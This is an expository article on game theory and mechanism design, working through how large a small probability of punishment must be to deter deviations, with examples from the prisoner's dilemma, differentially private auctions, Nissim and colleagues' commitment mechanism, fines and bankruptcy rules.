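# Deterring deviations with a small probability of punishment, and how large that probability must be

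## Deviations, punishments and lotteries: the ideas needed

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. A recurring problem is how to keep players to an agreement or a set of rules when one of them could do slightly better by breaking it. One remedy is a large penalty that is imposed only rarely. Suppose that a player gains 1 by breaking an agreement and loses 200 if punished. If a breach leads to punishment with probability 1 in 100, a player who breaks the agreement gains 1 and loses 2 on average, so keeping the agreement is better even though 99 breaches in 100 go unpunished.

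The arithmetic is easy. It is harder to say how small the probability can be, and what can replace the 200 when no court enforces the agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling faced both questions while writing about nuclear deterrence around 1960. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) reconstructs his reasoning with two countries that dispute a piece of territory. One country can commit itself to mobilise if its rival does. The response need not be certain, since a high enough probability of it already makes the rival prefer peace. If the rival may want war regardless, any probability beyond that only does harm, because the threatening country will sometimes have to carry out its threat. That country therefore has a reason to look for the smallest probability that works.

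### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each of them, and a rule that fixes every player's payoff for every combination of strategies. Such a combination, with one strategy per player, is a strategy profile. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). With payoffs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes as common values, the game looks like this, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

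| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When chance is involved, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. If Column cooperates with probability 0.9, Row can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 from defecting. Deterrence by a 1-in-100 chance of punishment depends entirely on players making this comparison, so it would fail against someone who treats a chance of 1 in 100 as zero.

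Defecting is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other strategy gives a higher payoff, whatever the other player does. In this game it always gives a strictly higher payoff, 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which each player's strategy is optimal against the strategies of the others. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating alone drops from 1 to 0, and it is the only one in this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. That difference of 2 is the deviation gain, g, which is the most a player can gain in expected payoff by departing from the prescribed behaviour without an added punishment.

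A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, which is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. Suppose the two suspects play 100 rounds, with payoffs averaged per round, and each cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every later round. The best deviation is to defect in the last round, which earns an extra 2, or 0.02 on average. Defecting one round earlier gains nothing, because the last two rounds then earn 5 + 1 instead of 3 + 3. So the profile is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.02.

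It is still far from an exact equilibrium. Players who take every gain, however small, will both defect in round 100. They then have nothing to protect in round 99, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The exact equilibrium therefore gives a payoff of 1, while allowing an error of 0.02 makes a payoff of about 3 possible. One response, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to suppose that people cannot tell such nearly equal totals apart, or do not care about the difference. Deterrence is meant for players who notice the difference and care about it.

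A deviator's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold the deviator, who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because Column's harshest move is to defect and Row's best response is to defect too. With three or more players, the minimax payoff can depend on whether the punishers can coordinate their random choices without the deviator's knowledge, because a joint lottery is harder to evade when the deviator cannot predict its outcome.

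A punishment profile is the set of actions or the outcome, with one component per player, that the players use to penalize a deviation. The punishment loss, L, is how much worse off a deviator is than a complier when the punishment is carried out. A small probability of punishment is enough only if L is much larger than the gain from deviating, g, and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it isn't. Suppose a referee sometimes checks the moves and cuts a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 1. A punished defector gets 2 less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so L equals g, and the referee must step in at least half the time for defection to bring no expected gain.

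Repetition can make L much larger, and the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it well before anybody published it, describes how much that achieves. Informally, if a game is repeated without end, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimax by punishing deviations. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the classical version for players who discount the future sufficiently little. The discount factor, δ, is the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's, or equivalently the probability that the game continues. "Feasible" means that the players can reach the payoffs by mixing the cells of the table. If they cooperate in half the rounds, and in the other half Row defects while Column cooperates, Row averages 4 and Column 1.5. Both averages exceed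 the minimax of 1, so patient players can sustain even this unequal arrangement. The theorem does not predict which of the many possible agreements will come about.

### Mechanisms, reports and outcomes

Sometimes a designer writes the rules without any agreement among the players. A mechanism is a rule that turns players' reports or actions into an outcome, possibly by lottery. The definition goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In his version, participants send messages, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. In the simplest mechanisms, each player's message is a report of her type, meaning whatever she privately knows that matters to the outcome, such as how much an object is worth to her.

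The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) uses the sale of a piano to show why people misreport what they know. Erika owns the piano and Peter may buy it. Both report what it is worth to them, and if Peter's figure is higher, they trade at the price halfway between. Suppose the piano is worth 40 to Erika and 80 to Peter. If both are honest, the price is 60 and Erika gains 20. If she reports 60 instead, the price rises to 70 and she gains 30. She does not know Peter's figure, so she may lose the sale by lying, but a slight exaggeration increases her gain on average. Economists have proved that no mechanism with voluntary participation can produce a trade exactly when the buyer values the piano more.

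A mechanism is truthful if no player can gain by misreporting. If a piano is sold at a fixed price of 50 instead of by haggling, a buyer has no reason to lie about whether it is worth more than that to him. But he also has no strong reason to report his exact value. If the piano is worth 80 to him, reporting 90 gives the same result. A mechanism is strictly truthful if every misreport leaves the player worse off.

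### Where approximation errors come from

Many mechanisms and agreements are only approximate equilibria, in which a participant may gain by deviating, but by at most the approximation error, ε. To deter deviations, a designer has to know where ε comes from and how large it is.

One source of randomness is deliberate noise. Without it, exact optimisation gives a single report a lot of influence over the outcome. Suppose a seller of software, which costs nothing to copy, asks two bidders for their values and then posts the price that would bring in the most revenue. The true values are 1 and 0.4. If both bidders report truthfully, a price of 1 sells one copy and a price of 0.4 sells two, for 0.8 in total, so the seller posts 1 and the first bidder gets no surplus. If she had reported 0.4, the price would have been 0.4 and she would have gained 0.6.

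The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, removes most of a participant's influence on the outcome by drawing it at random, with better outcomes more likely. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, works through the pricing case. Prices and values lie between 0 and 1, and the seller gives each price a weight of exp(ε × revenue / 2), then draws a price with probability proportional to its weight. One bidder's report can change the revenue at a given price by at most 1, so it changes that price's weight by a factor of at most exp(ε/2). The sum of all the weights also changes by at most that factor, so the probability of any price changes by a factor of at most exp(ε), or about 1 per cent if ε is 0.01. At any given price, a bidder does best by reporting honestly. A lie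 can therefore benefit the bidder only by influencing the price, and if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected gain is at most ε.

The noise reduces revenue. Roth bounds the likely shortfall by a quantity of order (log n)/ε for n bidders, so halving the temptation to lie doubles the bound on the loss. A more awkward problem is that approximate truthfulness is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because when one report barely matters, nobody loses much by lying either. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, point out that in McSherry and Talwar's mechanisms every strategy, including lying, is approximately dominant, and that a lie can even dominate the truth.

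Carrying out an agreement with imperfect computation also introduces errors. Fudenberg and Maskin note that players without a shared lottery can approximate one by switching between actions over time. In the lopsided arrangement above, Row would defect alone in the first round, both would cooperate in the second, and the two would keep alternating. With δ = 0.9, Row averages about 4.05 instead of 4, and Column 1.42 instead of 1.5, because Row's good rounds come first. This error in the payoffs tempts a player to deviate only if it pushes that player's payoff close to the minimax, where the others have little left to take away.

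In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) treat players as computer programs with limited running time. When one program deviates, the others use encrypted messages to share a random seed, from which they generate a joint punishment that the deviator cannot reliably predict. The punishment is only pseudorandom, so no efficient program can distinguish it from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. A deviator may still guess some of it and earn slightly more than the minimax payoff. This excess shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the size of the game.

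Halpern and colleagues observe that even true random bits leave a small error, because no fixed number of fair coin flips produces a probability of exactly 1/3. Suppose a deviator loses 2 with probability 1/3 and gains 1 otherwise, for an average of zero. With eight coin flips, the nearest available probability is 85/256, and the deviation is worth (171 − 170)/256, or about 0.004. With sixteen flips, it is worth 1/65,536. Rounding up to 86/256 would remove the gain in this case, but when one lottery has to balance the incentives of several players, rounding against one may favour another.

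### Three places for a small probability

A designer can apply the small probability to the choice of outcome, the discovery of a breach, or the start of a later punishment. Each option requires different things of the people who run the scheme.

Nissim and colleagues build the punishment into the choice of outcome. Their mechanism is a lottery that nearly always runs a noisy, near-optimal rule but, with a small probability q called the mixing rate, runs a separate branch whose only purpose is to make liars worse off. They give the example of a government that can afford two of three retraining programmes. Each candidate values her first, second and third choices at 3, 2 and 1, and may be tempted to rank her second choice last so that her favourite is kept. In the punishing branch, the government draws a pair of programmes at random and assigns each candidate to whichever of the two she ranked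 higher. One time in three the draw leaves out her favourite, and her false ranking then puts her in the programme worth 1 instead of the one worth 2. Her average loss from lying is therefore 1/3 within the branch, or 1/150 overall if the branch runs once in 50 times. That is enough to deter the lie once the population is so large that one false report gains less than 1/150 under the noisy rule. Any false ranking of three programmes reverses at least one pair, so every lie lowers the liar's expected value in the branch, and nobody has to find out who lied.

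A fine requires someone to discover the deviation. In *Multi-round Master-Worker Computing* (2015), a master hands out computations, verifies the answers with some probability, and punishes the workers it catches cheating. The detection probability, ρ, is the probability that a deviation is discovered. In one version, workers in equilibrium cheat with some fixed probability, so a single wrong answer doesn't show that a worker deviated from the equilibrium. The workers instead punish one another when the number of wrong answers, high or low, would be very unlikely if everyone had kept to that probability. Compliant workers can therefore trigger the punishment by chance. The false-alarm probability, φ, is the probability that a player who complied is treated as a deviator.

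Players who expect to meet again can instead use a random trigger, in which a deviation makes the others more likely to start punishing later. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 2 today. If the other player responds by defecting for good, the defector gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, and with δ = 0.99 those losses add up to 198. The player who punishes loses the same amount. A trigger that goes off after slightly more than 1 in 100 defections is therefore enough to deter them, whereas the referee in the single round had to step in half the time.

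## How large the probability of punishment must be

The referee's probability of one half and the trigger's probability of about 1 in 100 come from the same inequality. It compares what a deviator can expect to gain when no punishment comes with what the deviator can expect to lose when it does.

### The inequality in its two forms

Suppose that an ordinary rule runs with probability 1 − q, and that a punishing branch replaces it with probability q. A deviator gains at most ε under the ordinary rule, and in the branch does worse than a complier by at least L. Deviating does not pay if

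(1 − q)ε ≤ qL, or equivalently q ≥ ε/(ε + L).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.5, the smallest sufficient q is 0.01/0.51, or 1.96 per cent. When ε is much smaller than L, the simpler ratio ε/L is close enough, and here it gives 2 per cent.

A fine differs slightly from a punishment that replaces the ordinary outcome, because the deviator keeps the gain. If F is the fine and q the probability of having to pay it, the condition is ε ≤ qF, or q ≥ ε/F. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (Leung and Lui, 2014) uses this condition. In it, a designer checks m randomly chosen players out of n and fines every liar among them, so q is m/n. The fine and replacement conditions are the same if L is the punished deviator's net loss, F − ε. For example, the referee takes 4 from a defector who has gained 2, leaving a net loss of 2. The minimum probability is 2/4 by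 the fine formula and 2/(2 + 2) by the replacement formula, which both equal 1/2.

At the threshold, a deviator may be indifferent. Above it, deviating lowers the deviator's expected payoff by at least qL − (1 − q)ε, which is about 0.005 in the example if q is 3 per cent. *Privacy as a Tool for Mechanism Design* (Roth, 2014) derives the replacement form and calls the mechanism strictly truthful even at the threshold, although the guaranteed margin there is zero. A designer can guarantee a strict incentive by rounding q up.

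Published conditions often require a larger q than necessary. Nissim and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − q, as does Roth (2011) in *Differential Privacy and Mechanism Design*, but this has little effect. In the retraining example, with q at 1 in 50, the simplified condition tolerates gains of up to 1/150 and the exact one gains of up to 1/147. A second simplification by Nissim and colleagues makes q about twice as large as necessary. In the software-pricing example, a lie could gain at most ε, the mechanism's privacy parameter, but they bound the gain by 2ε. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, explain the doubling as a convenient rounding of an exponential.

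Punishment may not be needed to deter such small gains. Roth's 2011 lecture raises the possibility that people feel guilty about lying, or that a profitable lie is hard to find. If guilt or the effort of searching lowers the payoff from lying by h, whether or not the lie is punished, the condition relaxes to (1 − q)ε ≤ qL + h, and no punishment is necessary once h reaches ε. But a designer can rarely observe h, and it may well be close to zero for a firm that hires specialists to look for profitable lies.

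### Only the difference made by the deviation counts

L measures how much worse off a deviator is than a complier in the same branch, not how unpleasant the branch is. Suppose a designer destroys everybody's payoff with probability 2 per cent, whatever they reported. This threat is severe, but it deters nobody because honest and dishonest players suffer equally, and the liar still has an expected gain of 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098.

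A branch that ignores reports has the same defect. Roth noted in a 2011 lecture that picking an outcome at random is truthful, because a lie changes nothing, but this also means that L is zero. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2015) measures a mechanism's manipulability by the most that anyone could gain from a false report, and proves that a lottery between two mechanisms is no more manipulable than the weighted average of the two. If a designer knows only that the second mechanism is truthful, this result bounds the gain by (1 − q)ε, which reaches zero only when q is 1. A small q can bring the gain to zero only if lying makes the agent worse off under the second mechanism.

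L can also be too small because the branch is unlikely to punish any particular liar. In one branch that Nissim and colleagues consider, a randomly chosen person dictates the outcome. A liar loses only if chosen, which happens with probability 1/n in a population of n. If that loss is 1 and there are 1,000 people, L is 0.001, and an error of 0.01 requires a q of 91 per cent. Nissim and colleagues prefer a branch that holds each person to the consequences of his or her own report, so L depends on the number of possible outcomes rather than the size of the population. Roth's 2014 lecture sets L equal to γ/|S|, where |S| is the number of outcomes the branch draws from and γ is the gap, the smallest loss that the worst outcome for a liar imposes.

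Using the largest gain for ε and the smallest loss for L is safe, but it can make q larger than necessary because the two may belong to different deviations. Suppose a large lie gains 0.01 and loses 0.5 in the branch, while a small one gains 0.001 and loses 0.05. With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.05, the formula gives a q of 17 per cent. But each lie's ratio of gain to loss is 1 to 50, so a q of 2 per cent deters both. The exact requirement is that q/(1 − q) be at least the highest ratio of gain to loss among all possible deviations.

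### Why small lies can survive

That ratio may have no upper limit. Suppose that players can lie by any amount x, however small, and that a lie gains kx under the ordinary rule and loses cx² in the punishing branch. The ratio is k/(cx), which grows without bound as x shrinks, so no q below 1 deters every lie. The expected gain is (1 − q)kx − qcx², and the best lie is x = (1 − q)k/(2qc). With k = 0.01 and c = 1:

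| q | Best lie | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.00045 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.00008 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0000125 |

At q = 0.05, every lie smaller than 0.19 is profitable. Raising q makes the surviving lies smaller without ever removing them.

Quadratic losses arise naturally in a problem studied by Nissim and colleagues, in which a planner places facilities, such as schools, along a line and residents may report any point on it as their home. In the punishing branch, the planner places the facilities at random and assigns each resident to the one nearest the reported home. With facilities in two places, a lie that moves the reported home by a distance x changes the assignment only if the midpoint between the facilities falls between the true and reported homes, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to x. The extra distance the liar then travels is also at most proportional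 to x. The expected loss is therefore of order x², while the gain under the ordinary rule can be of order x.

They deter only lies above a threshold and tolerate the rest. If every report is within β of the truth, the average distance travelled rises by at most 2β on top of the error from the noise. This tolerance weakens the guarantee, because the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n) as the population n grows when homes are on a fixed grid, but only in proportion to ln n / n^(1/3) when homes can be anywhere on the line. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) gives a similar guarantee for forecasting contests. Any report further from the forecaster's real belief than a chosen tolerance is strictly dominated, but smaller distortions may remain. Halving the tolerance requires twice as much noise in the scores.

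A grid repairs the argument because it sets a smallest possible lie. If reports must be multiples of 0.2, the smallest lie gains 0.002 and loses 0.04 in the example above, and q = 0.05 is enough to deter it. Larger lies have a lower ratio of gain to loss, so the same q deters them too. A finer grid requires a larger q, which rises to 0.09 with steps of 0.1 and to 0.5 with steps of 0.01.

The other repair is to use a loss that shrinks no faster than the gain as the lie gets smaller. If a lie of size x loses at least ℓx in the branch, x cancels from both sides and the condition becomes q ≥ k/(k + ℓ). Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) analyse losses of this type in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*. In their model, several creditors claim shares of an estate too small to pay them all, and each bears a cost for every unit claimed falsely. Over-reporting is never profitable if and only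 if the cost per unit is at least the most that one more unit of claim can add to a creditor's award.

The Contested Garment rule, which comes from the Talmud, divides an estate of 100 between creditors with claims of 80 and 60 by giving them 60 and 40. Each additional unit a creditor claims brings half a unit more. An expected penalty of 0.5 per false unit therefore removes the gain from every exaggeration, and a higher one makes the truth the only best response. A court that examined one claim in 50 would have to charge 25 for each false unit to reach an expected penalty of 0.5. At an expected penalty of 0.4, every exaggeration up to the size of the estate would be profitable. Zumer and colleagues also discuss a model by Kartik with an example in which the cost of lying is quadratic. Such a cost is nearly zero for the smallest lies, so it does not deter them.

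Leung and Lui's fine is the same for every lie, so relative to the size of the lie, it deters small lies even more strongly. This assumes that the inspector can tell a tiny lie from an honest mistake. Otherwise, a designer who punishes tiny misreports as harshly as large ones will also punish many people who were only careless.

Some repairs need no punishing branch. *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018) proves one, which it attributes to Nisan, for a seller facing a single buyer. In the original mechanism, the buyer can gain at most ε by misreporting. The seller cuts every price by the fraction √ε and lets the buyer choose directly from the resulting menu, so there is nothing to misreport. The buyer might still choose a much cheaper option than the original mechanism would have assigned, but the discount is larger on expensive options. Moving to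 an option that was cheaper by t gives up √ε × t of the discount for an advantage of at most ε at the original prices, so the move can be attractive only if t is at most √ε. If ε is 0.0001, the discount is 1 per cent and only moves with t up to 0.01 can be attractive. A larger discount would rule out more of these moves but give away more revenue.

*An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and Velegkas, 2019) gives methods for converting any approximately truthful mechanism with many buyers into an exactly truthful one with negligible loss of revenue. Here "truthful" means truthful on average over the other participants' types. These methods need samples from the distribution of types, or in the most general case full knowledge of it, while the lottery with a punishing branch needs neither.

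### From errors in probabilities to errors in incentives

The error ε often comes from an error in probabilities. For example, eight coin flips gave a probability of 85/256 instead of 1/3. A designer may also misjudge how many buyers have high values. A standard measure of such errors is the total variation distance η, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the coin-flip example, η is 1/3 − 85/256 = 1/768.

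*On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (Makur, Mertzanidis and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when a designer builds a mechanism on a slightly wrong distribution of types. The analysis relies on pairing draws from two distributions so that they differ only with probability η. The payoffs are the same when the draws coincide, and they differ by at most B, the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, when the draws differ. The two expected payoffs are therefore within ηB of each other.

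In an exact equilibrium, complying is at least as good as deviating. Replacing the equilibrium's lotteries with approximations that are within η can lower the payoff from complying by up to ηB and raise the payoff from deviating by up to ηB, so the gain from deviating is at most 2ηB. Substituting 2ηB for ε gives a smallest sufficient q of about 2ηB/L, so the probability of punishment has to scale linearly with the sampling error η.

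In the coin-flip example, a deviator loses 2 or gains 1, so B is 3 and the bound is 6/768, or about 0.0078. The actual gain was half the bound, 1/256, because only the payoff from deviating had changed. If L is 0.5, the bound gives a q of about 1.5 per cent. Using sixteen flips instead of eight reduces q to about 0.006 per cent.

The distance η has to be small given everything a player knows when choosing. Suppose a bidder receives a certain signal 1 time in 100, and the designer thinks it always means strong competition when it does so only half the time. Over all cases, the designer's distribution and the true one are 0.005 apart. For a bidder who has just seen the signal, they are 0.5 apart, and the bound must use 0.5. Makur and colleagues' guarantee for mechanisms that depend on beliefs about other participants therefore exempts a small share of types, who may have more to gain. If truth-telling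 is best whatever the others report, a wrong belief about them gives no reason to lie.

A designer who knows how fast the error η shrinks, for instance as a computation runs longer, can choose q without knowing B or L by making it shrink more slowly than η. One such choice is q = √η. This is large enough when √η is at least 2ηB/L, or equivalently when √η is at most L/(2B), which eventually holds for any positive L as η shrinks. With η at 1 in 10,000, q is 1 per cent and works if L is at least a fiftieth of B. With η at 1 in a million, q is 0.1 per cent and L can be as small as a five-hundredth of B.

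Because the designer doesn't know L, the rule can set q much higher than necessary. In the second case, if L were known to equal B/2, a q of 4 in a million would have been enough, and √η is 250 times that. The designer also can't tell from the rule whether the error is already small enough at a given moment. The rule is therefore good for proving that some sufficiently accurate mechanism works, but poor for choosing q in a mechanism that is about to be used.

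### What compliers pay

If the punishing branch replaces the ordinary outcome, everyone is exposed to it, including people who would never have deviated. Let D be how much worse off a complier is under the branch than under the ordinary outcome. Each person's expected loss is then qD. With q at 2 per cent and D at 0.3, that is 0.006, more than half of the 0.01 that a successful deviator could have gained. In a group of 1,000, the total expected loss is 6. On these numbers, the remedy is worthwhile only if the deviations would have harmed the group considerably more than they benefited the deviators.

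Lowering ε reduces q, but in a noisy mechanism it also makes the ordinary outcome worse. Suppose that the noise lowers each participant's payoff by 0.00005/ε, that the branch lowers a complier's payoff by 1 when it runs, and that L is 0.5. At ε = 0.005, the noise causes a loss of 0.01, and the branch, which has to run about 1 per cent of the time, adds an expected loss of 0.01. Halving or doubling ε raises the total loss from 0.02 to 0.025. In the mechanisms of Nissim and colleagues, the loss from noise at any given ε is roughly inversely proportional to the number of participants. The smallest achievable total loss per person is then roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so quadrupling the number of participants roughly halves the loss.

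Mennle and Seuken's results suggest that, among mechanisms that make the best possible use of the manipulability they allow, the first small amount of manipulability improves outcomes the most, and each further amount improves them no more than the one before. A designer who reduces manipulability therefore gives up the most, per unit removed, just before reaching exact truthfulness. If participants really do ignore gains below 0.001, it makes sense to stop at that level.

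In Leung and Lui's scheme only liars are fined, so honest players lose nothing as long as the inspector makes no mistakes. In their example, with a fine of 10,000ε, checking 0.1 per cent of the players is enough to deter even coalitions of ten. Checking 0.01 per cent would deter a single liar, but a coalition needs more because one member's lie can benefit all ten, who could then share the fine. Somebody has to pay for the checks, and the scheme works only for facts that can be checked, such as an address or an income, and not for preferences.

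Even with fines, honest people may end up paying for deterrence. Zumer and colleagues allow the cost of proving a true claim to rise with the cost of making a false one, as it would if the court discouraged exaggeration by demanding more evidence from everyone. Suppose proving a true claim costs a fifth as much per unit as making a false one. The Contested Garment rule requires a rate of 0.5, so the creditors with true claims of 80 and 60 spend 8 and 6 on proof, and 14 per cent of the estate is lost although nobody has lied. The court must also set its rate high enough to deter the most profitable exaggeration that could occur in any case, and honest creditors bear the corresponding cost in every case.

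### Attitudes to risk and unknown gains

The inequality weights gains and losses only by their probabilities. If payoffs are in money, this assumes that players are risk neutral, but they may be risk averse or risk seeking.

A risk-neutral person who has 100, and who would gain 1 by cheating undetected but lose 50 overall if caught, is deterred when the probability of being caught exceeds 1/51, or 1.96 per cent. If the person's utility is the square root of wealth, a common way to represent risk aversion, this threshold falls to about 1.7 per cent. If it is the square of wealth, so that the person likes risk, the threshold rises to about 2.6 per cent. A rare large penalty therefore works best on risk-averse people, and its probability should not be set on the assumption that everyone is risk-averse if others may be tempted too.

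That calculation assumes that compliance carries no risk. In a lottery with a punishing branch, honest players also face risk, and a cautious player may lie to reduce it. Suppose that in the punishing branch the truth leads to 10 or 0 with equal probability, while a lie leads to 4 for certain. Lying lowers the player's average payoff by 1, which deters a risk-neutral player, but a player whose utility is the square root of the payoff prefers the certain 4. *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (2013) warns of this problem for any mechanism that is truthful only on average over its own random draws.

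Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, solve it with insurance. The designer collects 5 from the player after a good draw and pays out 5 after a bad one, so a truthful player always receives the expected payoff of 5. A liar's average payoff stays at 4, and no risk-averse player prefers an average of 4 to a certain 5. The designer doesn't need to know how cautious anyone is, but must be able to calculate the expected payoff and both collect and pay money. The method doesn't protect against players who enjoy risk.

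If the payoffs are utilities that already reflect attitudes to risk, risk neutrality is no longer an extra assumption. But ε and L are then harder to measure, because they can't be taken from financial accounts. Mennle and Seuken scale every participant's utility to lie between 0 and 1, and point out that ε would not be a useful measure without such bounds. The choice of units does not affect q, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by ten multiplies both ε and L by ten.

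A gain that the punishment leaves untouched does raise the necessary q. Suppose one report can change the probability of an outcome by at most 1 percentage point, and a participant has a side bet worth 5 on that outcome. The bet alone makes a lie worth up to 0.05. If the branch draws its outcome independently of the reports, the lie does not affect the bet there, so L remains 0.5 and the necessary q rises from 2 to 9 per cent.

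The gain also rises when players coordinate their reports or when the same report is used more than once. Pai and Roth show that the bound on this gain for a differentially private mechanism grows in proportion to the number of people who coordinate, and doubles when two such mechanisms use the same reports. A q that is large enough for one person and one mechanism may therefore be too small for ten colleagues who coordinate, or for a form that several agencies use.

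Overestimating the gain from deviating usually does less harm than underestimating it. If a designer prepares for ε = 0.02 when the true gain is 0.01, the branch runs about twice as often as necessary, and compliers lose another 2 per cent of D. If the designer prepares for 0.01 and the true gain is 0.015, deviating still yields about 0.005, so a player who takes every gain, however small, will still deviate.

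## Making an approximately truthful mechanism exactly truthful

A designer usually has to estimate the gain from deviating, but in the construction of Nissim and colleagues, the designer limits it by adding enough noise to a decision to keep the gain from lying below a chosen ε. With a small probability, the mechanism instead uses a procedure in which every lie leaves the liar worse off, which removes the remaining incentive to lie. The retraining lottery was a small case of this. The general version works for many different goals and requires no payments.

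Truthful mechanisms this general are rare. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if participants may have any preferences, a deterministic truthful mechanism with three or more possible outcomes must let one participant dictate the result. Payments avoid this problem when the goal is to maximise the participants' total value, but not for goals in general. Nissim and colleagues avoid the theorem's limit because they accept an outcome slightly worse than the best, and because their planner can restrict what people do after the decision.

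### Noise that makes one report nearly irrelevant

Suppose n people send reports and a planner gives every possible outcome a score between 0 and 1, such as people's average payoff or a seller's revenue per customer. The method requires that changing one report changes the score of any outcome by at most d/n, where d is a constant. For the average payoff, d is 1.

The exponential mechanism, used earlier to set a price, gives each outcome a weight of exp(nε × score / 2d) and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Changing one report changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). Computer scientists call this property ε-differential privacy. They introduced it to stop outsiders from working out one person's data from a published result, but it also limits the gain from a lie to ε if payoffs are between 0 and 1.

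A liar also loses at most ε, so honesty has little advantage and sometimes has a disadvantage. Nissim and colleagues describe a seller of software who chooses between prices of 0.5 and 1. Suppose each buyer values the software at either 0.7 or 1.2. A buyer who values it at 1.2 would buy at either price but prefers to pay 0.5. Reporting 0.7 makes the lower price more likely whatever the others report, so lying is a dominant strategy, although each liar gains less than ε. If every buyer values the software at 1.2 and reports 0.7, the seller will almost certainly charge 0.5 and earn half of what was possible.

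The noise also lowers the expected score, by at most 2d ln|S| / (nε), where |S| is the number of possible outcomes. This bound follows from a result that Huang and Kannan, in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, take from statistical physics. Of all lotteries over outcomes, the exponential mechanism maximises the expected score plus 2d/(nε) times the entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a lottery is, from 0 when one outcome is certain to ln|S| when all are equally likely. Always choosing the best outcome has zero entropy, so its total is the best score. The exponential mechanism's total is at least as high, and entropy contributes at most 2d ln|S| / (nε) to it.

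Leung and Lui try to avoid this loss by relying on participants' uncertainty about one another instead of adding noise. Their guarantee then depends on assumptions about how types are distributed, which Nissim and colleagues do not need.

### Holding people to their reports

After most of the planner's decisions, people still have a choice to make. A customer sees the price and decides whether to buy, and a family sees where the schools are and picks one. Nissim and colleagues call this choice a reaction. In the rare branch, which they call the commitment mechanism, the planner ignores the reports, draws one of the |S| outcomes at random, and then holds each person to the reaction that would be best for them if their report were true.

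In the software example, the planner sets the price at 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. If the price is 1, a buyer who values the software at 1.2 but reported 0.7 cannot buy it and misses a gain of 0.2, while a buyer who values it at 0.7 but reported 1.2 must buy it and loses 0.3. If the price is 0.5, neither lie hurts the buyer.

The gap γ summarises these losses. For each pair of a true type t and a false type b, take the outcome at which acting like b hurts t the most. The gap is the smallest of these worst losses:

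γ = min over t ≠ b of max over s of [u(t, s, r(t, s)) − u(t, s, r(b, s))].

Here r(b, s) is the best reaction to outcome s for someone of type b, and u is the payoff. In the software example, γ is 0.2. If two types react the same way to every outcome, γ is 0 and the method fails.

In the branch, a lie lowers the liar's expected payoff by at least γ/|S|. The reports do not affect which outcome the planner draws, and a person cannot gain under any outcome by reacting like somebody else. The liar loses at least γ under at least one outcome, which the planner draws with probability 1/|S|. For software buyers, the bound is 0.2/2 = 0.1.

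### Why the mixture is truthful

The planner runs the noisy choice with probability 1 − q and the commitment mechanism with probability q. Compared with the truth, a lie gains at most ε in the noisy choice and loses at least γ/|S| in the commitment mechanism, so its expected gain is at most (1 − q)ε − qγ/|S|. This is zero or less if

q ≥ ε|S| / (γ + ε|S|).

This is the threshold in Roth's 2014 lecture. It is the general inequality with L replaced by γ/|S|. When ε = 0.001, the software seller needs a q of just under 1 per cent.

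Both bounds hold whatever the other people report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The only property of the exponential mechanism that the proof uses is the bound ε, so a designer can build a hybrid from any efficient but slightly manipulable mechanism and any mechanism in which every lie makes the liar worse off.

The guarantee weakens if a person's payoff depends on what others know. Nissim and colleagues consider apartment owners who may buy fire insurance. Owners in the same building share a risk, and each has some information about it. The planner makes each owner take the choice that is best given all the building's reports. If a neighbour lies, that choice may be wrong for an honest owner, who might do better by lying in the opposite direction. So honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too.

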